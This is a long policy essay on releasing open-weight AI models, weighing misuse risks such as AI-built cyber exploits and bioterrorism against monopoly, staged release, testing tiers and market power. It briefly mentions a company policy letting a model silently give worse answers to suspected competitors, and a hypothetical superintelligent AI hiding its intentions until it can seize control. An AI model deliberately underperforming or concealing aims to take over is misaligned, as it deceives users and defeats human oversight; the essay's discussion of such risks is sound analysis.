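Brooks took a similar view of the strongest models. In August 2025, OpenAI released its open model GPT-OSS two days before the more capable, closed GPT-5. Meta had delayed its largest open model. Brooks saw a consensus forming that companies should openly release only models that lag behind the frontier. He thought governments should instead permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures couldn't reduce. Those measures might include checks by fertiliser sellers and synthetic-biology companies.

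Brooks accepts restrictions on software that has no plausible lawful use, and he would, if necessary, require outside evaluation before release. This puts him surprisingly close to Amodei, who also wants testing. They would probably disagree most about a model with ambiguous test results, because Brooks wants strong evidence of serious risk before a government restricts anything.

He argues that risk depends on confidence as well as on probability and severity. Treating confidence as a separate factor can count the same doubt twice. If an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to give terrorists a 2% chance of success or no chance at all, the overall estimate is already 1%. Reducing it again because the evidence is uncertain would understate the danger.

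A better reason to demand strong evidence is that officials can use vague fears to justify almost any restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But Brooks also acknowledges that developers may discover a model's dangerous abilities only after they can no longer withdraw it. A rule of waiting for confident evidence works badly in that case.

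The July letter led by Nvidia and Microsoft concedes more about the danger, admitting "real and distinct risks." Its signatories still reject prohibition, mainly because, they argue, defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They add that closed models aren't inherently safe, because someone could breach or misuse them, or they could fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

Closed models can fail, but that is only a reason to scrutinise them too. The point about defenders supports giving them access, which a company can do without publishing weights. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The letter is more persuasive about the many small organisations that no company would select for such a programme.

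The signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That has the same drawback as Brooks's rule.

### Objecting to big companies on ordinary grounds

Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe can still object to a few companies controlling it. Suppose a hospital has built its scheduling and billing around one company's model. The company can double the price or retire the model, and the hospital may need months to switch. This power comes from the hospital's dependence, so the company would have it even if the model were no better at strategy than a good clerk.

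Most of the letter's complaints are about market power, the ability to set terms for people who have few alternatives. Its signatories want lower prices and more competition, and they don't want customers locked into a single provider. Brooks's fear of "digital feudalism" is also about market power.

The worry about single points of failure doesn't require superintelligence either. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meltdown and Spectre, attacks that exposed vast numbers of computers because so many relied on Intel and ARM-based processors. A flaw in a model that thousands of businesses use could do similar damage. Open weights only partly solve this problem. Brooks counts more than 160,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen, and a weakness in Qwen might survive in many of them. But the people running those copies can repair or replace them without waiting for Alibaba, and Alibaba can't switch them all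 off.

The inconsistency charge fails against complaints about a company's market power, because people who download the company's model don't get that power. A criminal with a copy of the model a hospital uses can't raise the hospital's bills. An advocate can therefore call the company's market position intolerable and the model's release harmless without contradiction.

Narayanan and Kapoor list mass surveillance and support for authoritarian governments among the harms that even normal AI might bring. They also imagine a company whose AI agent controls almost every consumer device, so that one failure destroys data on a catastrophic scale. This fits their general view, because the company's reach comes from the devices, which someone who downloads the agent doesn't get. But their analysis excludes military AI, so it does little to address the fear that a ruler will replace soldiers with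 machines.

An advocate of open-sourcing who takes this view can't also claim that AI will bring world-changing power. If a model's abilities will soon let its owner overpower governments, those abilities would probably help a terrorist too. Even if only a company with huge data centres could use them to take over, AI would still be extremely dangerous in some hands. The advocate would then be making Zuckerberg's argument, and would have to show that spreading AI would keep the danger in check.

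Keeping to ordinary complaints avoids this problem, but it also limits the benefit the advocate can claim for release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that open models save their users $50 billion a year and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The savings justify release only if release adds less than half a percentage point to the yearly chance of catastrophe. Someone who expected release to prevent a permanent dictatorship could accept a much larger risk. People who hold the low-risk view can't, so their case depends heavily on the risk being low.

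### Judgements that rested on older models

Kapoor and colleagues worked through their example in early 2024, when Llama 2 was a prominent open model. By October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on Firefox, according to *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). This doesn't refute the earlier example, which was about finding flaws, not exploiting them, but it casts doubt on the sixth step's assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. To its credit, the method made this assumption easy to find.

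Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the view's inventors, have since changed their minds about part of the danger. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity and were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. They now think AI agents might plausibly shift the balance towards attackers, and they want urgent action.

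They still hold their larger theory. They point out that the public learned about misbehaving agents while those agents were still far from being able to do serious harm, which is what they would expect if AI develops gradually. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called advanced AI transformative but still expected human institutions to limit how fast it changes society. They also expected highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, societies need resilience whether or not it was wise to publish the weights.

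In August 2025, Brooks claimed that the best models offered bad actors "only negligible advantages." That claim is now hard to maintain for hacking. His rule holds up better than his estimate, because strong evidence of danger could now justify restricting a model under the same rule.

Nathan Lambert writes the newsletter Interconnects and has long defended open models. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, he expected open models to need 6 to 18 months to reproduce what closed laboratories could do. He also estimated, in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, that running a model of that size would take about 100 advanced processors and cost roughly $10,000 a day, which few criminals could afford for long. But Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about four months later, and one of the Firefox attacks cost only about a tenth of Lambert's daily figure. Barry's *Open-weight AI models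 are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 near the short end of Lambert's range.

Lambert later wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos. After a wave of serious software flaws nicknamed Black October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but added that he was "nervous about it". He noted that an attacker with a Firefox exploit still needs victims to visit the right website. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for the expensive and turbulent period ahead.

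Other reassurances rest on weaker evidence. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) observed in July that AI had been good at deceiving people for a few years without revolutionising attackers' work, and that "the sky has not fallen". That was before GLM-5.3, and the effect of AI that writes deceptive messages is a poor guide to what criminals will do with a model that can build attacks by itself.

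### How small risks add up

Even an accurate estimate of marginal risk can mislead if the baseline changes with every release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of GPT-OSS, compared GPT-OSS with models that people could already use, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. The larger version of GPT-OSS scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Rival open models did about as well, and the best models were within five points of the estimated score of human experts. By this measure, GPT-OSS added little to what was already available, but once OpenAI had published it, the next developer could count it as part of the baseline.

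Suppose a rule forbids any release that raises an amateur's chance of completing an attack by more than 1 percentage point over the best model already available. Twenty releases that each add 0.9 points would all pass, and together they would raise the chance by 18 points without anyone having decided that an increase of that size was acceptable.

Each developer in this example can truthfully say that withholding its own model would prevent very little, so a limit on the total increase in risk has to apply to all of them. Evaluators could compare each new model both with its latest rival and with a fixed baseline, such as what an amateur could do with the tools of 2023. They should also count any improvement in defences since then, because better screening of DNA orders might cancel some of the increase.

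If evaluators compare an open model with closed ones on raw ability alone, ignoring the closed models' safeguards, they may overstate the help criminals can already get and so understate what an open release would add. Kapoor and colleagues would also ask how well those safeguards work, since some are easy to evade.

The risk also changes after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes triggers for evaluating a model again, because later fine-tuning can weaken its protections. Hospitals and DNA suppliers can use a second evaluation to learn what they need to prepare for.

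## Proposals to delay release or share control without releasing the weights

Someone who fears both misuse of AI and monopoly over it can support options between publishing a model's weights immediately and never publishing them. A developer can publish the weights later, when other people have had time to prepare, or publish only models that pass certain tests. The public can also gain some power over a model whose weights stay private. People who propose these options accept both fears without contradicting themselves. But somebody has to decide when a model is ready for release and who may use it until then, and whoever decides gets some of the power the proposals were meant to spread.

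### How far open models lag

Open models trail the best closed ones, which already creates an unplanned delay. People can study a new ability in a closed model for some months before anyone can download a model that has it.

Several groups have estimated how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used Epoch AI's general index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covered only hacking. Barry also looked at hacking, using an Epoch AI index. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compared results on 17 benchmarks, some public and some private.

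| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 by a stricter test |
| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

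The estimated lag depends partly on what counts as catching up. For each day, Edwards and Emberson took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This favors open models, because one can count as caught up with a slightly lower score. When they required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

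The gap between open and closed models also depends on the task. AISI's range comes mostly from one open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or just lost track of a long plan.

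Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are. Developers can tune a model to do well on questions they have seen, and Edwards and Emberson suspect that open developers do this more aggressively. Their estimate of the gap between open and closed models also leaves out closed models that nobody outside the laboratory can test, so it understates the lead of the models available to the laboratories' own staff.

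Open models' lag in months is also different from their gap in ability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but scored 51 on an index where the best closed model scored 60. On Epoch AI's index, the average gap in early 2026 was 8 points. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, so at that pace open developers would need about seven months to gain 8 points.

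In hacking, open-weight models have stayed roughly half a year behind closed ones. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Moonshot's model, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

### What defenders can do in half a year

Software makers can fix many vulnerabilities during a delay. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that one Firefox release then fixed 271 vulnerabilities. Work with an earlier Claude model had led to fixes for 22. In *a year to fix security*, the programmer jyn credits two similar programmes at the American laboratories, Glasswing and Daybreak, with a lot of good work before such abilities became downloadable.

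But a fix protects only the people who install it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix because some users are slow to update. AI makes those months more dangerous because it can work backwards from a fix to the flaw. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built 8 working attacks from 18 recent Firefox patches without human help. A browser that updates itself overnight may be safe before an open model catches up, but a hospital with old machines and two technicians may not be. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

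Half a year is much too short to prepare for a new pathogen. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, which was a record, and most of the world waited longer for a dose. Defenders would also have less to work with than Mozilla did. A software maker can use a closed model to find exactly which flaws to fix, but defenders couldn't use a virus-designing model to learn which virus an attacker will choose. Governments couldn't vaccinate everyone against a disease that doesn't exist yet, though they could use the time to tighten the screening of DNA orders.

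The delay also has a drawback for anyone who fears monopoly, because the closed laboratories have the best models to themselves while defenders prepare. People who mainly fear a coup therefore want a shorter lag than people who mainly fear a virus. At present the compromise looks tolerable. Epoch AI's 8 points are about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and a newspaper or an opposition party with GPT-5 would hardly be helpless against a government with GPT-5.5. But if AI starts improving itself quickly, a half-year lead could become decisive.

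The half-year lag between closed models and comparable open ones is neither planned nor guaranteed. It depends on chips, money and how well open developers can copy closed models. A government could require developers of the strongest open models to let defenders use them through a controlled service for a fixed period, such as 90 days, before publishing the weights. Fixing the period would give officials and competitors less chance to drag the process out. Someone would still have to decide who counts as a defender, which so far the laboratories have mostly done themselves.

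### Alexander's argument for waiting

Alexander is neutral about open weights, although he doubts that they can last. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that people who worry about AI should not campaign for a ban now.

He starts from the theory that the public dislikes preparing for disasters but is eager to react to them, as it was after 9/11 and COVID. In his view, people who campaign for preventive rules therefore use up a lot of goodwill and usually lose. He thinks they should campaign for such rules only when waiting for the first small disaster, which he calls a foreshock, would be too late.

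An AI takeover meets that condition. A superintelligent AI that meant to seize control would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, so there would be no small takeover to learn from. Preparing for a takeover might also take years of research.

Alexander thinks hacking doesn't meet the condition. If criminals used open models to do billions of dollars of damage, he expects that everyone would panic and ban open weights long before the internet collapsed. Bioterrorism frightens him more, but he is reassured that most bioterrorists are bad at it. The median attack in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups killed no one. He argues that AI will make such people twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first sign might be an anthrax letter campaign that kills two people instead of one. The government would then "go into panic mode and ban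 everything".

He also thinks advocates of open weights are partly right. He would like people to enter the age of AI as "free yeomen" rather than "corporate serfs", and he believes there are fewer and harder ways to do this without open weights. He would be shocked if the advocates prevented even a small disaster, but he thinks they deserve the chance to try.

Most of this is advice to campaigners about how to use limited influence, and it gives a developer no reason to publish. Moonshot would use up no political goodwill by holding back its next model for three months, and a government that already has the votes for a testing law can pass it without waiting for anyone to die.

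### When the warning comes too late

Alexander himself raises what he considers the strongest counterargument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack in the time it takes AI to go from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand.

How likely that is depends on two rates. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If each doubling takes *d* years, and AI-assisted attacks happen at random *λ* times a year on average, the chance that the whole period passes without a single attack is

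e^(−9*λd*).

With one attack a year and a doubling every four months, the period lasts three years and the chance of no warning is about 5%. With a doubling every month, the chance rises to about 47%. If attacks happen only once every five years, it is about 55% even with a doubling every four months. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument could be fairly reliable or fail about half the time, depending on rates that nobody knows.

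Alexander replies that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, which would raise *λ*. This is plausible, since Amodei worries about people who would attack if they knew how. Alexander also expects hacking to get people's attention even if no biological attack does. But the public might then demand rules about hacking alone, and those might not cover a model that is poor at hacking but knows a lot about biological viruses.

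Danger may also grow unevenly as models improve. An attack might have ten steps, all of which have to work. If an amateur with a model succeeds at each step half the time, the whole attack works about once in a thousand attempts. If the next model raises the success rate at each step to 90%, the whole attack works about one time in three. That makes the attack about 350 times as likely to succeed, although the success rate at each step has less than doubled.

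Hacking tests have already shown a jump like this. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to take over a simulated network with fairly strong defences, but the later GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. If an open model improved that much in biology from one release to the next, there might be no smaller attack, like the anthrax letters, in between.

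Even after a clear warning, nobody can recall released weights. A government that bans open models after the first deaths can stop the next release, but the model the killer used will still be on thousands of computers. The ban comes in time only if the models already in circulation can't do anything much worse. That may be hard to know, because people get more out of a model as they learn to use it, so one that looked safe enough on the day of the ban could be more dangerous two years later with the same weights. Mozilla attributes its sudden success at finding bugs partly to better models and partly to better ways of steering and combining them.

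Alexander's prediction had its first test in the autumn of 2026, and the result was unclear. Lambert described Black October as the start of AI's cyber risks materialising. He cited a report that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain, which seemed to him like the system working. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro the following month. It isn't clear that criminals relied on open models in October, so perhaps the foreshock hasn't happened yet. But people will probably argue about whether any particular event counts as one, and meanwhile developers will publish stronger models.

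### Release that depends on tests

Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models. Elizabeth Seger of the British think tank Demos said on a Carnegie Council podcast that lawmakers had begun to require safety evaluations of very large models but hadn't settled what should happen after the results came in: "you find X, and then what?" She did not think such rules would entrench the biggest companies. Only those companies build models large enough to trigger the requirements, she argued, so the rules might restrain them while smaller developers caught up.

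In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) answer Seger's question by proposing tiers of access. Anyone could download most models. If a frontier model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank shares health data. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, where they could run the model without getting its weights. Government AI safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons.

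They want common standards because separate company rules achieve little. In May 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open model R1, updated the same month, scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure whether a model can help make such weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but nobody had tested both models against the same threshold.

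The tier for verified researchers is the least secure, because a single leak turns a restricted download into an open release. If 500 researchers have the weights and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 39%. In 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. A sandbox avoids this problem, but whoever runs it can watch the users and shut them out.

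Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any tier. Most of the world would then have no access to those models, just as if AI were kept closed. People worried about monopoly most want to share these same models. Tiers therefore help a lot with moderately dangerous models but hardly at all with the most powerful ones, unless people outside the company get some other kind of control.

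### Z.ai and its own rules

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, sets out a more detailed procedure. Before release, a developer should fine-tune its own model for misuse, as a well-funded criminal might, and measure what the altered version can do. It should then compare the result with existing tools and closed models, and consider who could get hold of the model and how well society could cope with the harm.

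The developer then puts the model in one of three zones. It can publish a green model, which would be acceptably safe even if someone modified it maliciously. It should restrict a yellow model or release it in stages, for example to vetted researchers first, and suspend the release of a red model. The standard is stricter than for closed models because the developer of an open model can't rely on filters and account bans.

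Z.ai staged its release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It had trained the model to find security flaws, and the model beat the leading American models on one test of that skill, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks, gave selected security partners access and worked on safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws.

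Two weeks is better than no delay, and few open developers have done as much. But Mozilla normally allows several months for slow users to install a fix. In October, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on Firefox. A staged release reduces the eventual danger only if defenders get enough done between stages, since the last stage is the same as an ordinary open release.

Under this framework, the developer makes the final decision. Z.ai helped write the rules, tests its own models and assigns the zones. The framework recommends outside audits for the strongest releases, but it says that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. That invites the unilateralist's curse, because the developer least worried about the risk will release first. The framework also leaves out loss of control, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release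 makes it worse. The omission is surprising because the owner of a closed model that misbehaves can at least switch it off everywhere.

Governments could take over the decision to release weights, but they haven't yet. The Next Web reports that the American framework for reviewing models before release doesn't yet cover open ones. If a government did take over, its officials would become the gatekeepers. Published criteria and a right of appeal would limit their power more than a private company's policy limits the company, but would not help much if the government itself wanted a monopoly.

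Paying developers might work where prohibiting release would be hard. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the American government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies. Developers could still publish without permission, so the scheme would give the government much less control over releases than a licence would. It would also give a reckless developer no reason to stop, and Chinese developers such as Moonshot wouldn't be eligible. Hedlin responds that the United States could share its safety methods with China, and that the two countries would find it easier to agree on rules if both had frontier open models to restrain.

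### Access, profit and a say in decisions

People who want to "democratise" AI may want access to it, a share of the profits or a part in governing it. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues draw this distinction in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), which weighs open release against its alternatives.

Open weights are very good at providing access, but they do much less to share revenue or control. A nurse who downloads Kimi K3 can use it for years without anyone's permission, but gets none of Moonshot's revenue and has no vote on what the company trains next. Conversely, a government could tax an AI company heavily and give the money to everyone, or let an elected body veto the company's most dangerous projects, without anyone outside the company seeing the weights.

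On the Carnegie Council podcast, Seger added that the harms of release come largely from the weights alone, while many of the benefits also require things like the training code and records of how the developer built the model. A company could share some of those benefits without publishing the weights by offering a research interface that lets outsiders study the model or fine-tune it for their own purposes. Seger also suggested keeping a model closed at first, studying how people use it, and deciding later whether to open it.

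This gives outsiders real power, but the company can take it back. A law could guarantee access on fair terms, just as telephone companies have to connect callers they dislike. That protection would depend heavily on the regulator enforcing the law. It would offer little protection when the government that enforces it orders a model offline, as Washington did with Fable and Mythos.

### A research commons

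Konwinski wants outsiders to be able to do more than use other people's models. He was alarmed when Anthropic adopted a policy under which its model could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be training competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. The company's assumption that it was entitled to set such a policy bothered Konwinski more than the policy itself.

He proposes a research commons, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies. It would bring together scientists from many institutions and give them enough computing power to work on the most capable systems without joining a closed laboratory. He expects this to improve safety because more people would be looking for mistakes.

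Konwinski says his answer is "not openness at all costs", and he takes cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously. But he doesn't say who would run the commons, or what it would do if its scientists built a model too dangerous to publish. If it kept the model private, its directors would be gatekeepers much like Anthropic's, except that they would have no shareholders. If it published the model, it would have the same problem as any open developer.

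The commons would also have limited power. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars, and admits that even a rich commons couldn't match the largest companies' budgets. He hopes scarcity will push its researchers towards ideas that the companies overlook. It might well do so, and any good safety ideas they found would be useful. But a commons that was always a year behind would still be a poor check on a company that used its best model to seize power.

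### Institutions between secrecy and release

Companies already let outside experts test their models, but they usually decide who gets access, what those experts may examine and how much they may publish. Asawa and Gonzalez propose non-profit institutions that would do frontier research themselves, train researchers and officials, and advise governments. Trusted scientists could examine the insides of closed models under rules that the companies don't write.

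They compare this with medicine, where a company develops a drug but regulators and outside researchers help decide whether it is safe to sell. They also mention nuclear weapons. Governments kept the designs secret, but enough independent scientists understood the physics to warn the public and argue with official policy. They think too few people outside AI companies understand how the best systems work.

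Such an institution would give the public better information and advice from a body with no product to sell. It would not give anyone a copy of the model, and it could not by itself stop a company from using a model. A drug regulator can keep a drug off the market because the law gives it that power. Without a similar law, the new institutions would be in roughly the same position as METR, but with more staff and computers.

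Asawa and Gonzalez admit that frontier laboratories started with much the same aim, but the cost of training pushed them to take investors' money, which created conflicts of interest. To avoid this, they propose permanent support from governments, philanthropists and industry. A government or AI company could still threaten to withdraw its funding, so it would matter how many funders there were and whether any one of them could shut the institution down.

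An institution like this would also be a gatekeeper, since it would decide which scientists to trust with a dangerous model. But it would operate alongside the companies rather than replace them. An executive who wanted to hide a model's abilities would have to deceive or silence people who don't work for the company, and scientists the institution turned away could still work with the weaker models that anyone can download.

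## Whether releasing the weights takes power away from large companies

Publishing a model's weights removes gatekeepers, but it protects people from powerful AI companies only to the extent that the companies' power lies in the weights. Some of it does, but a company such as OpenAI also has enormous computing power, training data that outsiders lack, employees who know how to use it, a vast number of customers and a next model already in development.

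### What comes with a download

Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 gets all of its weights and none of the chips that run them.

People who download the weights get the data and skill that went into the model only indirectly. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that nobody could reproduce K3 from scratch, because Moonshot published its code and some of its training tools but not its training data. Other firms can still build on the weights. In August 2026, Applied Compute described retraining K3 as a coding agent. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) explains that the company had to redesign parts of its software to handle such a large model, so even retraining took more expertise than most downloaders have.

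Releasing the weights doesn't give competitors the large companies' customers either. Taboga (2026) argues in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that customers often buy an assembled service rather than a model. A bank whose staff already write everything in Microsoft's software will probably use the AI that comes with it, even if a free model is just as good. The big providers also have contracts that customers trust and private records of how people use their products.

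Released weights give a competitor a good starting point, but they help least with building the next model. A company that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep paying for research.

### Running Kimi K3 and training its successor

In *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run*, Dugan (2026) worked out the price of running K3 for DigitalOcean, a cloud company that rents out the machines. The weights take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, and serving a single user takes about 1.5 terabytes in total. The cheapest suitable machine has eight recent AMD chips at about $4.76 an hour each, or roughly $27,800 a month whether or not anyone uses it.

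A newspaper or a hospital group could afford that. It would be a waste for one person, since even a heavy user would pay at most about $750 a month to use K3 through someone else's service. One machine can handle about 40 very long requests at once, or 600 short ones, so renting one starts to make sense at around 40 heavy users.

Large operators also run the same weights more cheaply. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends using at least 64 chips together. In one set of tests, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* put the cost of running K3 79% lower on a large Nvidia rack system than on a smaller server.

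Moonshot's announcement of K3 doesn't give a training cost, but other companies' spending gives an idea of what a successor would cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of it on the final training runs that produce finished models. Most of the rest went on experiments, data generation and models that OpenAI never released. They also found figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, in filings the companies made before going public. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives the price of a large data centre.

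| Expense | Cost | Multiple of a year's running costs for K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Running K3 on one eight-chip machine for a year | about $334,000 | 1 |
| MiniMax's research computing, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | about 420 |
| Z.ai's research computing, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | about 650 |
| OpenAI's research computing, 2024 | $5 billion | about 15,000 |
| Building a one-gigawatt data centre | $38 billion | about 114,000 |

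Tens of thousands of organisations could pay the first of these costs, far fewer could pay the second or third, and only a handful could pay the last two. The gap has probably widened since. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including the cost of serving its customers.

The table also offers some support for releasing weights. MiniMax and Z.ai stayed close to the frontier on 3 to 4% of OpenAI's research budget. Denain and Wu suggest that companies further back may be able to skip expensive experiments by learning what worked for the leaders, though they caution that three companies are too few to settle the question. A country or large firm that wants its own AI developer may therefore not need OpenAI's budget if it accepts being some months behind.

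Serving the public also takes a lot of hardware. By Dugan's figures for memory, a new company would need about 1,700 machines, at $46 million a month, to handle a million short requests to K3 at once. If the requests were very long, it would need 25,000 machines, at almost $700 million a month. Taboga reports that Moonshot itself had to pause new subscriptions after K3 came out because demand exceeded the capacity of its machines.

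### Market shares and prices

Open models have made the market more competitive. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) measures this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. It puts the market for language models at 4,558 in early 2023, close to the 5,000 that two equal companies would score, and at 2,086 in early 2026, close to the 2,000 that five would score. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% within 18 months.

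But DeepSeek's gain was less than half of OpenAI's loss, and closed competitors such as Anthropic and Google probably took much of the rest. The four largest companies still had 81% of the market. The paper calls this moderately concentrated, but the American merger guidelines of 2023 set the threshold for "highly concentrated" at 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

Open models have grown fastest among developers who can easily switch. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, closed models from outside China handled an average of about 70% of tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes) in the period that *State of AI* (2026) studied, mostly in 2025. By June 2026, open-weight models handled 69% of the tokens that Tunguz, an investor, could classify as open or closed. On a similar service run by Vercel, their share rose from 11% in April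 to 29% in June, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), and to 36% in July.

Open-weight models have a much smaller share of the spending. By Vercel's count, customers spent about 9% of their money on them in July. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that Anthropic had 32% of the tokens and 61% of the spending in June, but warns against treating one such service as the whole market. Both services attract developers who shop around, so they probably overstate how much people use open models. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies, which make most of the best open models, earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

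Prices follow a similar pattern. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Kimi K3's price advantage was much smaller. Taboga compares the cost of running several models through the same large set of tests, which accounts for K3 using more tokens than most. K3 cost $2,437, GPT-5.6 Sol $3,443 and Claude Fable 5 $5,631. The open GLM-5.2 cost only $712, but xAI's closed Grok 4.5 cost $640, so competition between closed companies evidently lowers prices too.

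Open models may hold prices down even for people who never use them. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, compares them to generic drugs. He argues that if the leading laboratories raised their prices fivefold overnight, a huge number of customers would switch to them, especially those with less demanding work. Because many companies can host the same open model, none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. This pressure on prices is the strongest evidence that releasing the weights reduces the power of large companies, but it applies to routine work, since customers who need the best model still have to pay Anthropic's or OpenAI's price.

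### Protection against losing access

A US order in June 2026 showed how quickly customers can lose a closed model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department's letter of June 12 required a licence for any foreign access to Fable and Mythos, even by Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

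The government did not publish the letter (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). In a statement quoted by Gulf News, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models but wanted it to use a transparent process set out in law (*AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*). In late June, officials restored access for some trusted partners. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that they lifted the controls on June 30 and that Fable was back the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

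A company in São Paulo that had built its business on Fable could do nothing about any of this, while a company running GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time, lost nothing. GLM-5.2 scored about five points below the best closed model on Artificial Analysis' index, so it was a decent fallback, though not a full replacement. Open weights give less protection to people who rely on an American cloud company to run their model, since the US government could give that company orders as well.

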